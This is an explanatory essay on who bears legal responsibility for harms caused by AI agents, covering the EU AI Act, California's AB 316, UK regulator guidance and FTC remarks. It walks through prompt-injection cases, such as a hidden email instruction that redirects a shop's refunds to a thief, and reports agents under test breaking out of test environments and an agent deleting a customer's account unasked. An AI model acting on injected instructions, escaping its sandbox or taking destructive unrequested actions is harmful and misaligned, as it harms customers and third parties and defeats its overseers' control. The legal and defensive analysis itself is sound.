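# What users owe when they deploy AI agents: safeguards, intended purpose, and the line between misuse and defect

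## AI agents, their users and the terms of the dispute

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, with limited supervision. It edits files, sends messages, spends money and runs code for whoever deploys it. A few years ago most people used AI models only as chatbots. By 2026 businesses and individuals were using agents to write software, deal with customers and handle household errands. When an agent makes a mistake, it can empty an account or delete an archive, and the loss sometimes falls on someone who had no part in using the agent. Lawyers, regulators and the companies that sell agents disagree about who should be responsible for such losses, and about how much users must know and do before they run an agent.

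The word "agent" has no legal definition. The European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, calls its use colloquial and often inconsistent. But the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers agents through its rules on AI systems and general-purpose AI models.

### From answering to acting

A chatbot produces text, and nothing further happens unless a person acts on it. An agent plans a step, takes it, reads the result and adjusts its plan, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs a person. The AI company Anthropic illustrates the loop in *Trustworthy agents in practice* with the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, and files the claim in the employer's system. The system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks for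 permission to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, a step nobody scripted. Once permitted, it reads the policy and continues.

*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the four British regulators in the DRCF, classes a system as an agent when it uses the information it finds in a loop of planning and acting. Web search alone doesn't qualify, since many chatbots can do it. The paper also sorts systems by autonomy. A "tool" does only what someone asks in the moment, while an "assistant" proposes next steps but leaves a person to carry them out. An "operator" completes a bounded job once someone has authorised it. The "collaborator" and the "autonomous actor" rank above these and need progressively less prompting. Questions of responsibility become harder to settle at about the operator level, because from there on nobody approves each step.

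How much harm an agent can do depends on what it can reach. That is set by its permissions, which are the actions the user or the software allows, and its credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that make other systems accept it as legitimate. Suppose an agent sorts a mailbox, and one message contains an order to forward the last ten emails to a stranger. Text that an agent reads and mistakes for instructions is called a prompt injection. An agent with permission to send mail may carry out the order, while one that can only read and label mail may make the same mistake without anything leaving the mailbox. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text and monitors traffic for it, but concedes that these defences are not guaranteed to work.

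Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom conclude in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent should never have broad or unrestricted access and should be used only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An intruder then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action is taken under the agent's trusted identity.

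Agents also lose money when no intruder is involved. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and managed stock well enough, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. Newer models and a second, supervising agent improved results in Anthropic's own offices, but the same set-up lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. Those models are now out of date, but the experiment still shows that an agent's skill at one delegated task, such as managing stock, may not extend to another, such as resisting haggling.

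### The chain of parties

Several parties usually stand between the model and the person who suffers a loss. Suppose a shop in Leeds sells second-hand furniture online. The owner subscribes to a customer-service agent that a software company built on a model it rents from an AI laboratory. She connects the agent to the shop's email and payment accounts and chooses its settings. Her assistant gives it instructions each morning. The agent answers customers' messages about deliveries and refunds.

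Here the laboratory is the model maker and the software company is the agent maker. The shop configures the agent, and the assistant instructs it. The customers are third parties, people whom an agent can harm although they neither made it nor ran it. ABC News reported a real case on 10 August 2026, in which an agent booking gym classes for its user removed a third party, another customer, from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed the incident the next day.

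The AI Act has its own names for some of these roles, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. If they all did business in the EU, the laboratory and the software company would be providers and the shop would be a deployer. The owner at home whose agent plans her holiday is a user in the ordinary sense, since she sets the agent to work and controls what it may access, but she is not a deployer.

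One party often holds several roles. Anthropic makes both the Claude models and agent products that run on them. A freelance bookkeeper who installs an agent on her laptop both configures and instructs it, and a programmer who writes his own agent on a rented model is both its maker and its user. A party's role can also change with how it uses a system. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a company that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk under the Act becomes its provider. A college that set a general office agent to decide on admissions could become a provider under that rule.

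Control over the agent is divided, as the roles are. Anthropic breaks an agent down into the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment in which it runs. In Leeds the laboratory controls the model, the software company controls most of the harness, and the owner decides which accounts to connect. Knowledge is also divided. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the model maker generally has the most technical expertise, while the deployer knows the setting, and that the model maker cannot foresee every risk that arises once somebody combines the model with particular tools and accounts. The British regulators describe a "many hands problem", in which accountability fragments along the chain. Anthropic likewise holds that security depends on choices by every party involved, a fair description that also suits its interests as a seller of both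 the model and the agent.

### Four ways of using an agent badly

The phrase "careless users" covers several different kinds of conduct. One is switching off a safeguard, which is a measure that limits what an agent can do or how much harm a mistake does. One of the most common safeguards is the approval prompt, which asks a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. The Leeds owner, tired of confirming refunds, sets the agent to pay them automatically. She has made a choice, perhaps despite a warning, and the software may well have logged when she made it.

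It is harder to blame anyone when a safeguard was never set up. If the product arrived with automatic payments already on and the owner never looked for a daily spending limit, she made no decision that a critic could point to, and much depends on the default the software company chose. The six cyber agencies regard overly broad access as a common design mistake, and give the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

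A user may also give an agent a task it was not made for. If the owner asks her customer-service agent to prepare the shop's tax return, the product may be unfit for the job even if every safeguard is in place and nobody intends harm. Whether she should have realised that depends on what the maker told her. Many agents, however, are not made for a particular task, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this general-purpose design makes it difficult to determine in advance where people will use them.

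Deliberately using an agent to do harm is a separate case. If the owner had the agent bill customers for chairs they never bought, she would be committing fraud, just as she would if she billed them herself, and a warning about safe settings would not stop her.

These kinds of conduct can occur together in a single event. The cyber agencies imagine an agent that installs security updates and can write to every part of a company's file system. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The employee did harm on purpose, but the company had never restricted the agent's access, so the agent could act on a request from someone outside the privileged IT group.

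### The legal terms

"Misuse" has different meanings in this debate. Gardhouse and colleagues use it for what malicious actors do with agents, whereas the AI Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes innocent behaviour.

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. A ladder's intended purpose, for example, might be household jobs by one person at a time. The evidence of a system's intended purpose is the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. A provider that advertises more than its instructions allow has therefore given conflicting evidence of that purpose.

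Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. An everyday example from outside AI is standing on the top step of a ladder to change a light bulb, despite the warning sticker.

The term "defect" comes from another law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires, as when a ladder's rung snaps under an adult of ordinary weight. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, among other circumstances, so a maker may still be liable when a user departs from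 the instructions.

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. A decorator who leaves a ladder unsecured in a busy doorway is negligent when it falls on a passer-by. To win, the passer-by must show what a careful decorator would have done. Users of AI agents have had much less time than decorators to work out what careful practice involves.

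Strict liability removes the need to show carelessness, so the buyer whose ladder rung snapped can recover from the manufacturer even if the factory took every sensible precaution. Under the directive, the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although courts may presume some of these in difficult cases. The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes and to data used professionally.

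Comparative fault divides a loss according to each party's share of the blame. If the buyer had noticed a crack in the rung and climbed up anyway, a court might award him half. The directive lets a court reduce a claim because of the injured person's own fault, but not because another party contributed to the damage. A visitor injured by an agent-controlled gate could therefore claim in full from the maker of a defective agent, even if the householder had switched off a safeguard.

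### One loss, three questions

The owner in Leeds has turned off the approval prompt for refunds. One night an email arrives that looks like a delivery query but contains hidden instructions to send all outstanding refunds to a new bank account. By morning the agent has sent four customers' refunds, £1,900 in total, to a thief.

The thief certainly broke a rule. Whether the shop did is less clear, and may depend on whether its owner reviewed the agent's work regularly and repaid her customers at once. Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, advises businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) to test their agents, have a person check the agents' decisions and act quickly on problems. Breaking consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. If the shop were in Lyon, it would be a deployer under the AI Act. But most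 of the Act's substantive duties, including those for deployers in Article 26, concern high-risk systems, and an agent that refunds wardrobes is unlikely to be one.

The shop still owes its customers the £1,900 it owed them before the theft, because paying a thief does not discharge a debt to a customer. The Competition and Markets Authority holds a business responsible for its agent as it would for an employee, even where another company designed or supplies the agent. The shop could then try to recover its loss from the software company, in contract or in negligence. Suppose the contract did not exclude such a claim, and a court put 60% of the blame on the owner for switching off the prompt and 40% on the company for letting an incoming email change payment details. The company would pay £760 and the shop would bear £1,140. The product liability directive would probably not help even if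 the shop were in Lyon, since stolen money hardly fits any kind of damage the directive lists.

The owner could have prevented the loss by leaving the prompt on. The software company could have required confirmation for every new bank account, which would have protected all its subscribers. The laboratory could have made the model more resistant to hidden instructions, though not immune. Of the three, the software company looks best placed to prevent such a loss, but in this example it may have broken no rule and may never have to pay anything.

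If the prompt had been on and a bug had skipped it, the shop would have a much stronger claim against the software company. The shop would still have to repay its customers first.

There are four competing views of who is responsible in cases like this one. One is that whoever runs an agent answers for what it does, because that person chose to use it and decided what it could access. Another, which shapes the EU AI Act, is that duties should depend on each party's role and the risk of the particular use. Critics of the makers argue that companies must design for the misuse they can foresee, since they know that people will tire of prompts and skip the manual. The fourth view is that some harms are the responsibility of neither user nor maker, because both took reasonable care, so victims must be compensated another way, such as through insurance.

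## The view that whoever runs an agent answers for it

Of the four views, this one is the hardest on the shop owner in Leeds. She wanted refunds handled overnight, she connected the payment account, and the agent saved her hours of work. Under this view, if the agent's mistakes cost somebody money, she pays them and then takes up any dispute with the software company herself.

### The case for making the user pay

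A software company that sells the same agent to ten thousand shops doesn't know which of them will connect it to a bank account and which will only let it answer questions about opening hours. Each shop's owner knows because she makes that choice. She also knows things about her business that no maker could, such as that her average sale is £120 and that a £900 refund should raise suspicion.

Whoever runs an agent also gets the benefit, and there is an economic argument for making them bear the costs too. Suppose an agent saves a business £500 a month but has a 2% chance each month of causing a stranger a £40,000 loss. The expected harm is £800 a month, which is more than the agent saves, but a business that never pays for the harm has no financial reason to stop using it. If the business has to pay, it will drop the agent or look for a way to make it safer. If £100 a month of human checking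 cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected harm would fall to £200 a month, and running the agent would produce a net gain of £200 a month.

Negligence law might also push the business to add the checking. But some agents may remain too dangerous even when used carefully, and a careful business would pay nothing under negligence law for the harm they cause, so it would have no reason to stop using them. This is the best economic argument for a stricter rule, though it assumes that the business can estimate the odds and has the £40,000.

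Holding the operator responsible also makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. A customer whose refund has vanished knows the name of the shop, but she has probably never heard of the software company, and even the shop may not know which laboratory's model the agent was running. If the shop must pay her first, she can bring her claim against a single defendant she already knows. The shop has the logs and a contract with its supplier, so it is better placed than she is to work out what went wrong.

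Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of causation. The theory treats every part of a system as independent and able to promise only its own behaviour. Whoever receives an offer therefore decides whether to accept it, and responsibility moves "downstream" to the receiver. In an AI agent, the language model only returns text, which may recommend using a tool, and the agent software either acts on the recommendation or declines to. Because the software could have declined, Burgess holds the agent's owner responsible for the action, and gives the end user "the final responsibility for using the entire chain of service".

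But a person can be free to refuse something without knowing when to refuse it. The Leeds owner could in principle have rejected any refund, but she had no reason to suspect that one. Burgess concedes that people accept terms of service with "half a thought", and leaves responsibility for serious bugs with the provider. Under this theory, a good share of the responsibility also falls on whoever assembled the agent, which in the Leeds case is the software company. The theory therefore gives less clear support for holding the user responsible than it first appears to.

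### Employers, principals and electronic agents

Under the rule of vicarious liability, courts have long made employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. If a shop's driver knocks down a cyclist while delivering a table, the cyclist can sue the shop, even if it chose a driver with a clean licence and trained him well. The cyclist must show that the driver committed a wrong and that it was closely enough connected with his job. If the driver had borrowed the van on a Sunday to go fishing, the shop would probably not be liable. Lawyers usually justify the rule by saying that the employer profits from the work, controls it and can insure against accidents. These reasons could also apply to a business running an AI agent.

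A second doctrine mostly concerns contracts. In law an "agent" is someone who acts for another person, the principal, who must honour deals the agent had authority to make. That authority can be real or apparent. Suppose the owner tells her assistant never to discount by more than 10%, and the assistant sells a £400 wardrobe for £300. The customer couldn't have known about the limit, so the sale stands. If the assistant had tried to sell the building, no sensible buyer would have believed she had the authority, so the owner could refuse. The buyer might sue the assistant for claiming a power she didn't have.

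It is doubtful that an AI agent is an agent in this sense. The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* treats this as a key open question because such tools have no legal personality. American lawyers have a fairly settled answer in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the case law, which classes computer programs as instruments of their users. On that view, the program's acts are the user's acts, so no question of the program's authority arises.

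Contract law already works this way for automated trading. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has enacted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. If an Ohio furniture dealer's agent agrees overnight to sell a $400 wardrobe for $340, the dealer can't void the sale on the grounds that he was asleep. If the agent had agreed to $4, ordinary contract law might release him, since the buyer must have realised the price was a mistake. The drafters also foresaw that such programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

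These rules are a firmer basis for the view than the comparison with employees, because they don't require the software to be a person. But they decide who is party to a contract, so they don't help a cyclist or anyone else harmed by an agent they never dealt with.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case on the subject involves a small sum and Air Canada's chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, and the chatbot told Moffatt toexpect that a full-fare ticket could be booked first and the bereavement discount requested later. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required the request before the flight. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and legal defences, retells the dispute from a BBC report. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct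 policy. It also argued, as the tribunal understood its case, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees. According to the committee's analysis, tribunal member Christopher Rivers considered it obvious that an airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

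Supporters of the view often cite the case, but it carries less weight than its fame suggests. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, which Moffatt then relied on to book. Most importantly, the claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation because the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not hold that a company must pay for everything its software does even if the company took reasonable care. And since Air Canada was the only respondent, the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a supplier should share the loss.

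### California's ban on blaming the machine

Air Canada's argument failed, and the California committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with one like it. California still passed a bill, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, has three subsections.

Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. AI agents clearly fit this definition. A payroll program that follows fixed rules probably doesn't, because it infers nothing.

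Under subsection (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The ban therefore covers the laboratory, the software company and the shop.

Subsection (c) preserves the defendant's other arguments. Suppose a householder's agent in Fresno leaves the garden sprinklers running overnight and floods the neighbour's garage, causing $9,000 of damage. The householder can't defend himself by saying the agent did it by itself. Subsection (c)(1) still lets him offer evidence on causation, perhaps that a water main burst the same night and would have flooded the garage anyway, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the flood. Subsection (c)(2) lets him offer evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", such as a maker whose faulty update disabled the timer.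 If the jury puts 70% of the fault on the maker, the householder's share is $2,700. For a loss like repair costs, though, California generally lets the neighbour collect the full $9,000 from either of them. If the householder pays it all, he has to pursue the maker for $6,300. The agent is presumably neither a person nor an entity, so the jury can't assign any fault to it.

Foreseeability is likely to cause the most argument. A defendant cannot plead that the agent acted autonomously but can plead that nobody could have predicted what it did, and for an unpredictable agent the two pleas are nearly the same. The householder's plea works better the less anyone understands the software, which seems backwards. A court could answer that he only had to foresee some flooding, and that anyone who leaves software in charge of a water supply can foresee that much. Many of these cases will probably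 depend on how broadly judges describe the harm.

The section creates no new liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said it would not make a case easier to prove. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The committee's summary of the April 2025 version mentions only the ban, but subsection (c) of the enacted law covers those three subjects, so the opponents seem to have got much of what they wanted.

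AB 316 therefore supports a narrower claim than the view that users should answer for their agents. It bars defendants from blaming the agent, but a defendant can still argue that another defendant is responsible.

### What the British regulators have said

The clearest official statement of the view is the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance of 9 March 2026, which compares agents to employees. Under the guidance, a business should "train" its agent by supplying the right data and writing suitable prompts. If it buys the agent from somebody else, it should check that the supplier has done this, and it may break the law if it doesn't. It should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions.

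One of the guidance's examples resembles the situation in Leeds. A shop promises a longer returns period than the law requires, but its agent sometimes ignores the promise when deciding on refunds. The regulator expects someone with appropriate experience to review the agent's exchanges regularly, notice the mistake and quickly correct the prompts. It would expect much the same of a manager supervising a new, overconfident employee.

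The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the law behind it is. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the authority can investigate a suspected breach of consumer law, order redress and impose a fine without first going to court. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons date this power to April 2025. So the Leeds shop can't break the law merely by ignoring the guidance, but it can by misleading customers about their refunds. A contract clause making the software company pay for such failures may get the shop its money back, but, as SCL's *When AI Acts* observes, it does not remove the shop's liability to the regulator.

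On 30 October the authority issued a joint statement with the Financial Conduct Authority, the data protection regulator (the ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). The statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The same four regulators had already said in their March paper that an agent's autonomy does not change organisations' responsibility for compliance, according to JD Supra's *DRCF Paper On The Future Of Agentic AI*.

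They followed it on 16 November with a joint letter to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the minister for AI. In it the DRCF (2026) members updated ministers on their work, set out what they expect of firms bringing personal agents to market, and complained that firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore (2026) quotes this complaint in *Latest Agentic Score*, a blog post that welcomes the letter and criticises the government for having no comparable position on agents that use public services.

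Neither document has legal force of its own. Regulators can't create duties by issuing a statement or writing to ministers, though each can enforce the statutes it already administers, and ministers can propose new ones. Both documents also support the view less strongly than the March guidance does, because they mainly concern the companies that supply personal agents and present users mostly as consumers who need protection.

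The ICO took a similar position in October, after reports that agents under test had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. It made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, rightly cautions that these were only enquiries and that the ICO has found nobody in breach. The ICO has also called for evidence to inform a statutory code on agentic AI, which would carry more weight than a joint statement.

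### Ferguson's tool

In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, has put this view most bluntly. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to companies describing agents in human terms, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability for outcomes they had caused. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls this the clearest message yet from an administration official on liability for autonomous agents.

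It fits a position that Ferguson has held for some time. In 2024 the commission penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented because he thought it wrong to punish the maker of a general-purpose tool for what its customers might do with it. After he became chair, the commission cancelled the order. The companies in the news in September 2026 were AI developers whose own agents had broken out of test environments, so he was again placing responsibility on whoever ran the tool, who this time was also its maker.

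A remark at a conference binds nobody, including the commission. Its formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluator METR, which press reports confirmed within a week of the event, could have legal consequences. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that businesses now face a de facto federal standard requiring tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task and with what permissions. Keeping such logs is sensible, but a six-word remark is weak evidence of a federal standard.

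The comparison with a tool also leaves out the difficult case, in which an agent does something nobody told it to do. In the blog post *Don't Blame the Bot*, Trent (2026) defends the user's responsibility as firmly as Ferguson does, but explains that programmers used to give software both a goal and a method, and now often give it only the goal. Suppose a manager tells an agent to resolve a customer's complaint, and the agent does so by deleting the customer's account. Trent would still hold the business responsible, because a human created the conditions that made the action possible. That may be right, but it bases responsibility on the decision to deploy the agent rather than on any instruction, and some laws depend on what a person intended. US hacking law, for example, is hard to apply to an intrusion that no human meant to happen.

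### Where the comparison with an employee fails

Comparing an agent to an employee works well enough for consumer law, because a customer wrongly refused a refund loses the same amount whether a person or a program refused it. The comparison soon becomes inadequate as an account of liability for accidents.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong. Software is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care, so it can't commit a wrong for its user to be liable for. In the case of the flooded garage in Fresno, a court would instead have to choose between two rules. It could treat the agent's acts as the householder's own, which would make him pay however careful he was, or it could hold him liable only if he was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the agent. Anyone who says that users are responsible for their agents "just like employees" has skipped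 this choice, which decides who bears the loss when a well-supervised agent goes wrong.

An agent also faces no personal penalty for the harm it causes. The shop's driver has his own reasons to avoid hitting the cyclist, since he could lose his job or his licence, and the cyclist could sue him. Trent points out that nobody can fire an agent or bring it before a regulator, and that it can't absorb the cost of a mistake. He concludes that the people who deployed it must absorb that cost. He is right about the agent, but its inability to pay doesn't establish which humans should, and the company that built it could also be made to pay.

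The most serious difference between an AI agent and an employee is that someone else trained the agent. A shop can interview an assistant, teach her the returns policy and watch her improve. It can write prompts for its AI agent and test it, but it can't inspect or retrain the model, and the software company may replace the model without the shop noticing. A worker supplied by another firm is a closer match. In the English case *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a borrowed fitter's mate flooded a factory, and the Court of Appeal held both the firm that supplied him and the firm that was using him vicariously liable, in equal shares. This comparison suggests that the shop and the software company should share the damages.

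Scale also matters. A shop assistant who misunderstands the returns policy misleads the customers she serves that week, while an agent can give the same wrong answer to every customer, and the same product may be giving it in a thousand other shops. The Competition and Markets Authority recognises part of this when it urges particular speed in fixing agents that deal with many people. But if a thousand shops make the same mistake on the same morning, it is odd to call that a thousand separate failures of supervision.

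Employment law also limits an employer's liability, but nobody has worked out how that limit applies to software. The shop, for example, isn't liable for what the driver does on a fishing trip. If a user sets an agent to sort invoices and it starts buying furniture at auction instead, it isn't obvious whether it is still acting within its job. Supporters of the view would say that an agent is never off duty, so the user answers for everything it does with the access she gave it. That rule is clear, but it is stricter than the one for employees.

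### Businesses and private individuals

Nearly all the official support for the view concerns businesses. The British guidance is for firms dealing with customers, and the consumer law behind it binds traders. A man whose agent haggles over a second-hand bicycle for his daughter is not a trader. The Federal Trade Commission polices commerce and has little interest in a family that uses an agent to book a holiday.

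For agents that serve private people, the British authorities have mostly looked to the supplier, rather than the user, to answer for what the agent does. The Competition and Markets Authority has described a hypothetical shopping and finance agent that monitors prices, switches providers and buys things for a consumer. According to the law firm Ashurst's summary, one safeguard the authority proposes is that the business takes accountability, including liability, for the agent's actions. But this is an illustration in a policy paper, and the law firm CMS's *AI shopping agents* describes the application of UK consumer law to such agents as uncertain and untested.

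However, the general law also covers private individuals. California's basic negligence rule makes "every person" responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the victims brought the injury on themselves. The ban on blaming AI applies to anyone who "used" it, with no exception for private individuals, and English negligence law doesn't exempt them either. In contract law, if a woman's agent buys non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend, the airline can probably keep her money, at least if the airline had no way of telling that the agent had made a mistake.

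Private users don't seem to expect to answer for what their agents do. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* (November 2026) covers a survey in which one in seven Britons worried that a personal agent could get them into legal trouble, but people were unwilling to accept responsibility and many would blame the agent's designer. They may be wrong about the law, but their expectations are still a problem for the economic case, because people who don't expect to pay for an agent's mistakes have little reason to spend money or time preventing them.

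Many of the harms will also be too small for anyone to sue over. The gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list to another person's agent might have had a grievance against that person, but hardly one that justified hiring a lawyer. The gym could do more, by restoring the customer's place and changing what its booking system allows agents to do.

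## The view that duties should follow role and risk, as in the EU AI Act

A lawsuit depends on a victim who knows about the harm. If an agent reads three hundred job applications overnight and rejects most of them on a bad criterion, the applicants get a rejection email and probably never learn that software made the choice. Making the employer liable for the mistake has little effect if nobody brings a claim. The EU's AI Act instead gives each company in the chain duties before any harm occurs, adds more when the use is more dangerous, and lets regulators punish a breach even if no victim has complained.

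### The case for writing duties in advance

Under negligence law, a judge decides what reasonable care required only after something has gone wrong. This is little help to an office manager who needs to know in advance whether her agent may send rejection letters by itself. A written duty to have a trained person oversee the agent also leaves much open, but she can start acting on it right away.

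Written duties can also influence users who couldn't afford to pay damages. A business with £3,000 in the bank can't lose much more than that, however large the claim, so it has too little reason to be careful, but a regulator can still require it to keep logs and train its staff. Written duties can also help careful firms compete. A recruitment agency that pays somebody to check its AI agent's rankings has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and it may lose clients to that rival unless both must check.

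The other part of the argument is that each duty should fall on whoever controls what it concerns. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) describes how the Act spreads responsibility for agents from the model to the finished system and its use. The clearest example of the idea is a recent amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus. It bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

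A company may not sell a system intended to make such images. It also may not sell one that produces them as a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless it has built in reasonable safeguards that account for foreseeable misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images on purpose. An advertising agency whose image tool produces one by accident has therefore not broken the ban, but an agency that tricks a lawful tool's filter to make one has. These duties match what each party controls, which is the filter for the maker and the request for the deployer.

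### Article 26, duty by duty

Article 26 contains most of the Act's duties for deployers, and it applies only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, or because they help to keep those products safe. Others are high-risk because of their intended purpose. Annex III lists these sensitive uses, which include recruiting and managing workers, marking exams and assessing people's creditworthiness.

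Suppose a warehouse in Lille buys an agent that its maker sells for assigning shifts and tasks based on each worker's past performance. Annex III covers this use, so once the rules apply, the warehouse will have the duties that the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out.

The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to use the agent as the instructions say. If the instructions require a manager to approve any shift change at less than 48 hours' notice, the technical measure might be keeping the approval prompt on, and the organisational one a rule against approving changes in bulk. Switching the prompt off would then break the law even if nobody was harmed. In Leeds, where no such rule applied, switching it off mattered only once the money had gone. But the duty depends on what the maker writes, and vague instructions require little of the deployer.

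The warehouse must also assign oversight of the agent to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must support them. A trainee on the night shift who can watch the agent's decisions but can't reverse them lacks the authority. On a sensible reading of the Act, a manager who can reverse them but has 600 to review by morning lacks the support, though the Act sets no limit on how much one person may oversee. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that effective oversight is expensive and can undermine the point of having an agent that works on its own.

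The duty to check input data fits agents less well. The warehouse must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose, to the extent that it controls them. The definition of input data in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, an annotated copy of the text, includes data that a system acquires directly, and agents acquire a lot of data this way. The warehouse decides which databases to connect, so it would be at fault if it supplied only day-shift scanner records and the agent then used them to judge night workers. It has much less control over a traffic website that the agent consults on its own. An email with hidden instructions is also input data, but a duty about representative data was plainly not written with that danger in mind.

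While the agent runs, the warehouse must monitor it on the basis of the instructions. If the warehouse has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the maker or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay, and stop using the agent. So if the agent keeps giving the heaviest work to pregnant women, the warehouse has to suspend it even though the fault may be the maker's. Suspending it may also require someone to cancel queued tasks and revoke credentials that still work. After a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, the warehouse must immediately inform the maker first, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator.

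The deployer must keep the agent's automatically generated logs for a period that suits the agent's purpose, and for at least six months. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for developers, explains that a useful log records what the agent requested, what happened, and which versions of the model and policy were in use. Recording both the request and the result matters if the agent asked to move a worker to nights and the rota system rejected the change. But the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, and the maker of a rented agent may hold most of the logs. The six-month minimum is also short, given that French law allows five years to sue over discrimination at work.

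Before it starts using the system, the warehouse must inform the affected workers and their representatives. For Annex III uses, a deployer must also inform anyone the system makes or helps make decisions about, including outsiders such as job applicants and borrowers. Public authorities must also check that the system is in an EU database, and may not use it if it isn't.

Article 26 does not mention spending limits, backups or narrow permissions. It requires a deployer to adopt them only if the maker's instructions call for them or monitoring shows they are needed.

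### Fines

A breach of Article 26 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a provider that neglects its own duties. For practices the Act bans, the maximum is €35 million or 7%.

Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures. If the Lille warehouse has 120 staff and a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine under Article 26 is €600,000. The Digital Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up, except for breaches of the outright bans. For a warehouse company with 600 staff and a turnover of €120 million, the change lowered the maximum fine from €15 million to €3.6 million.

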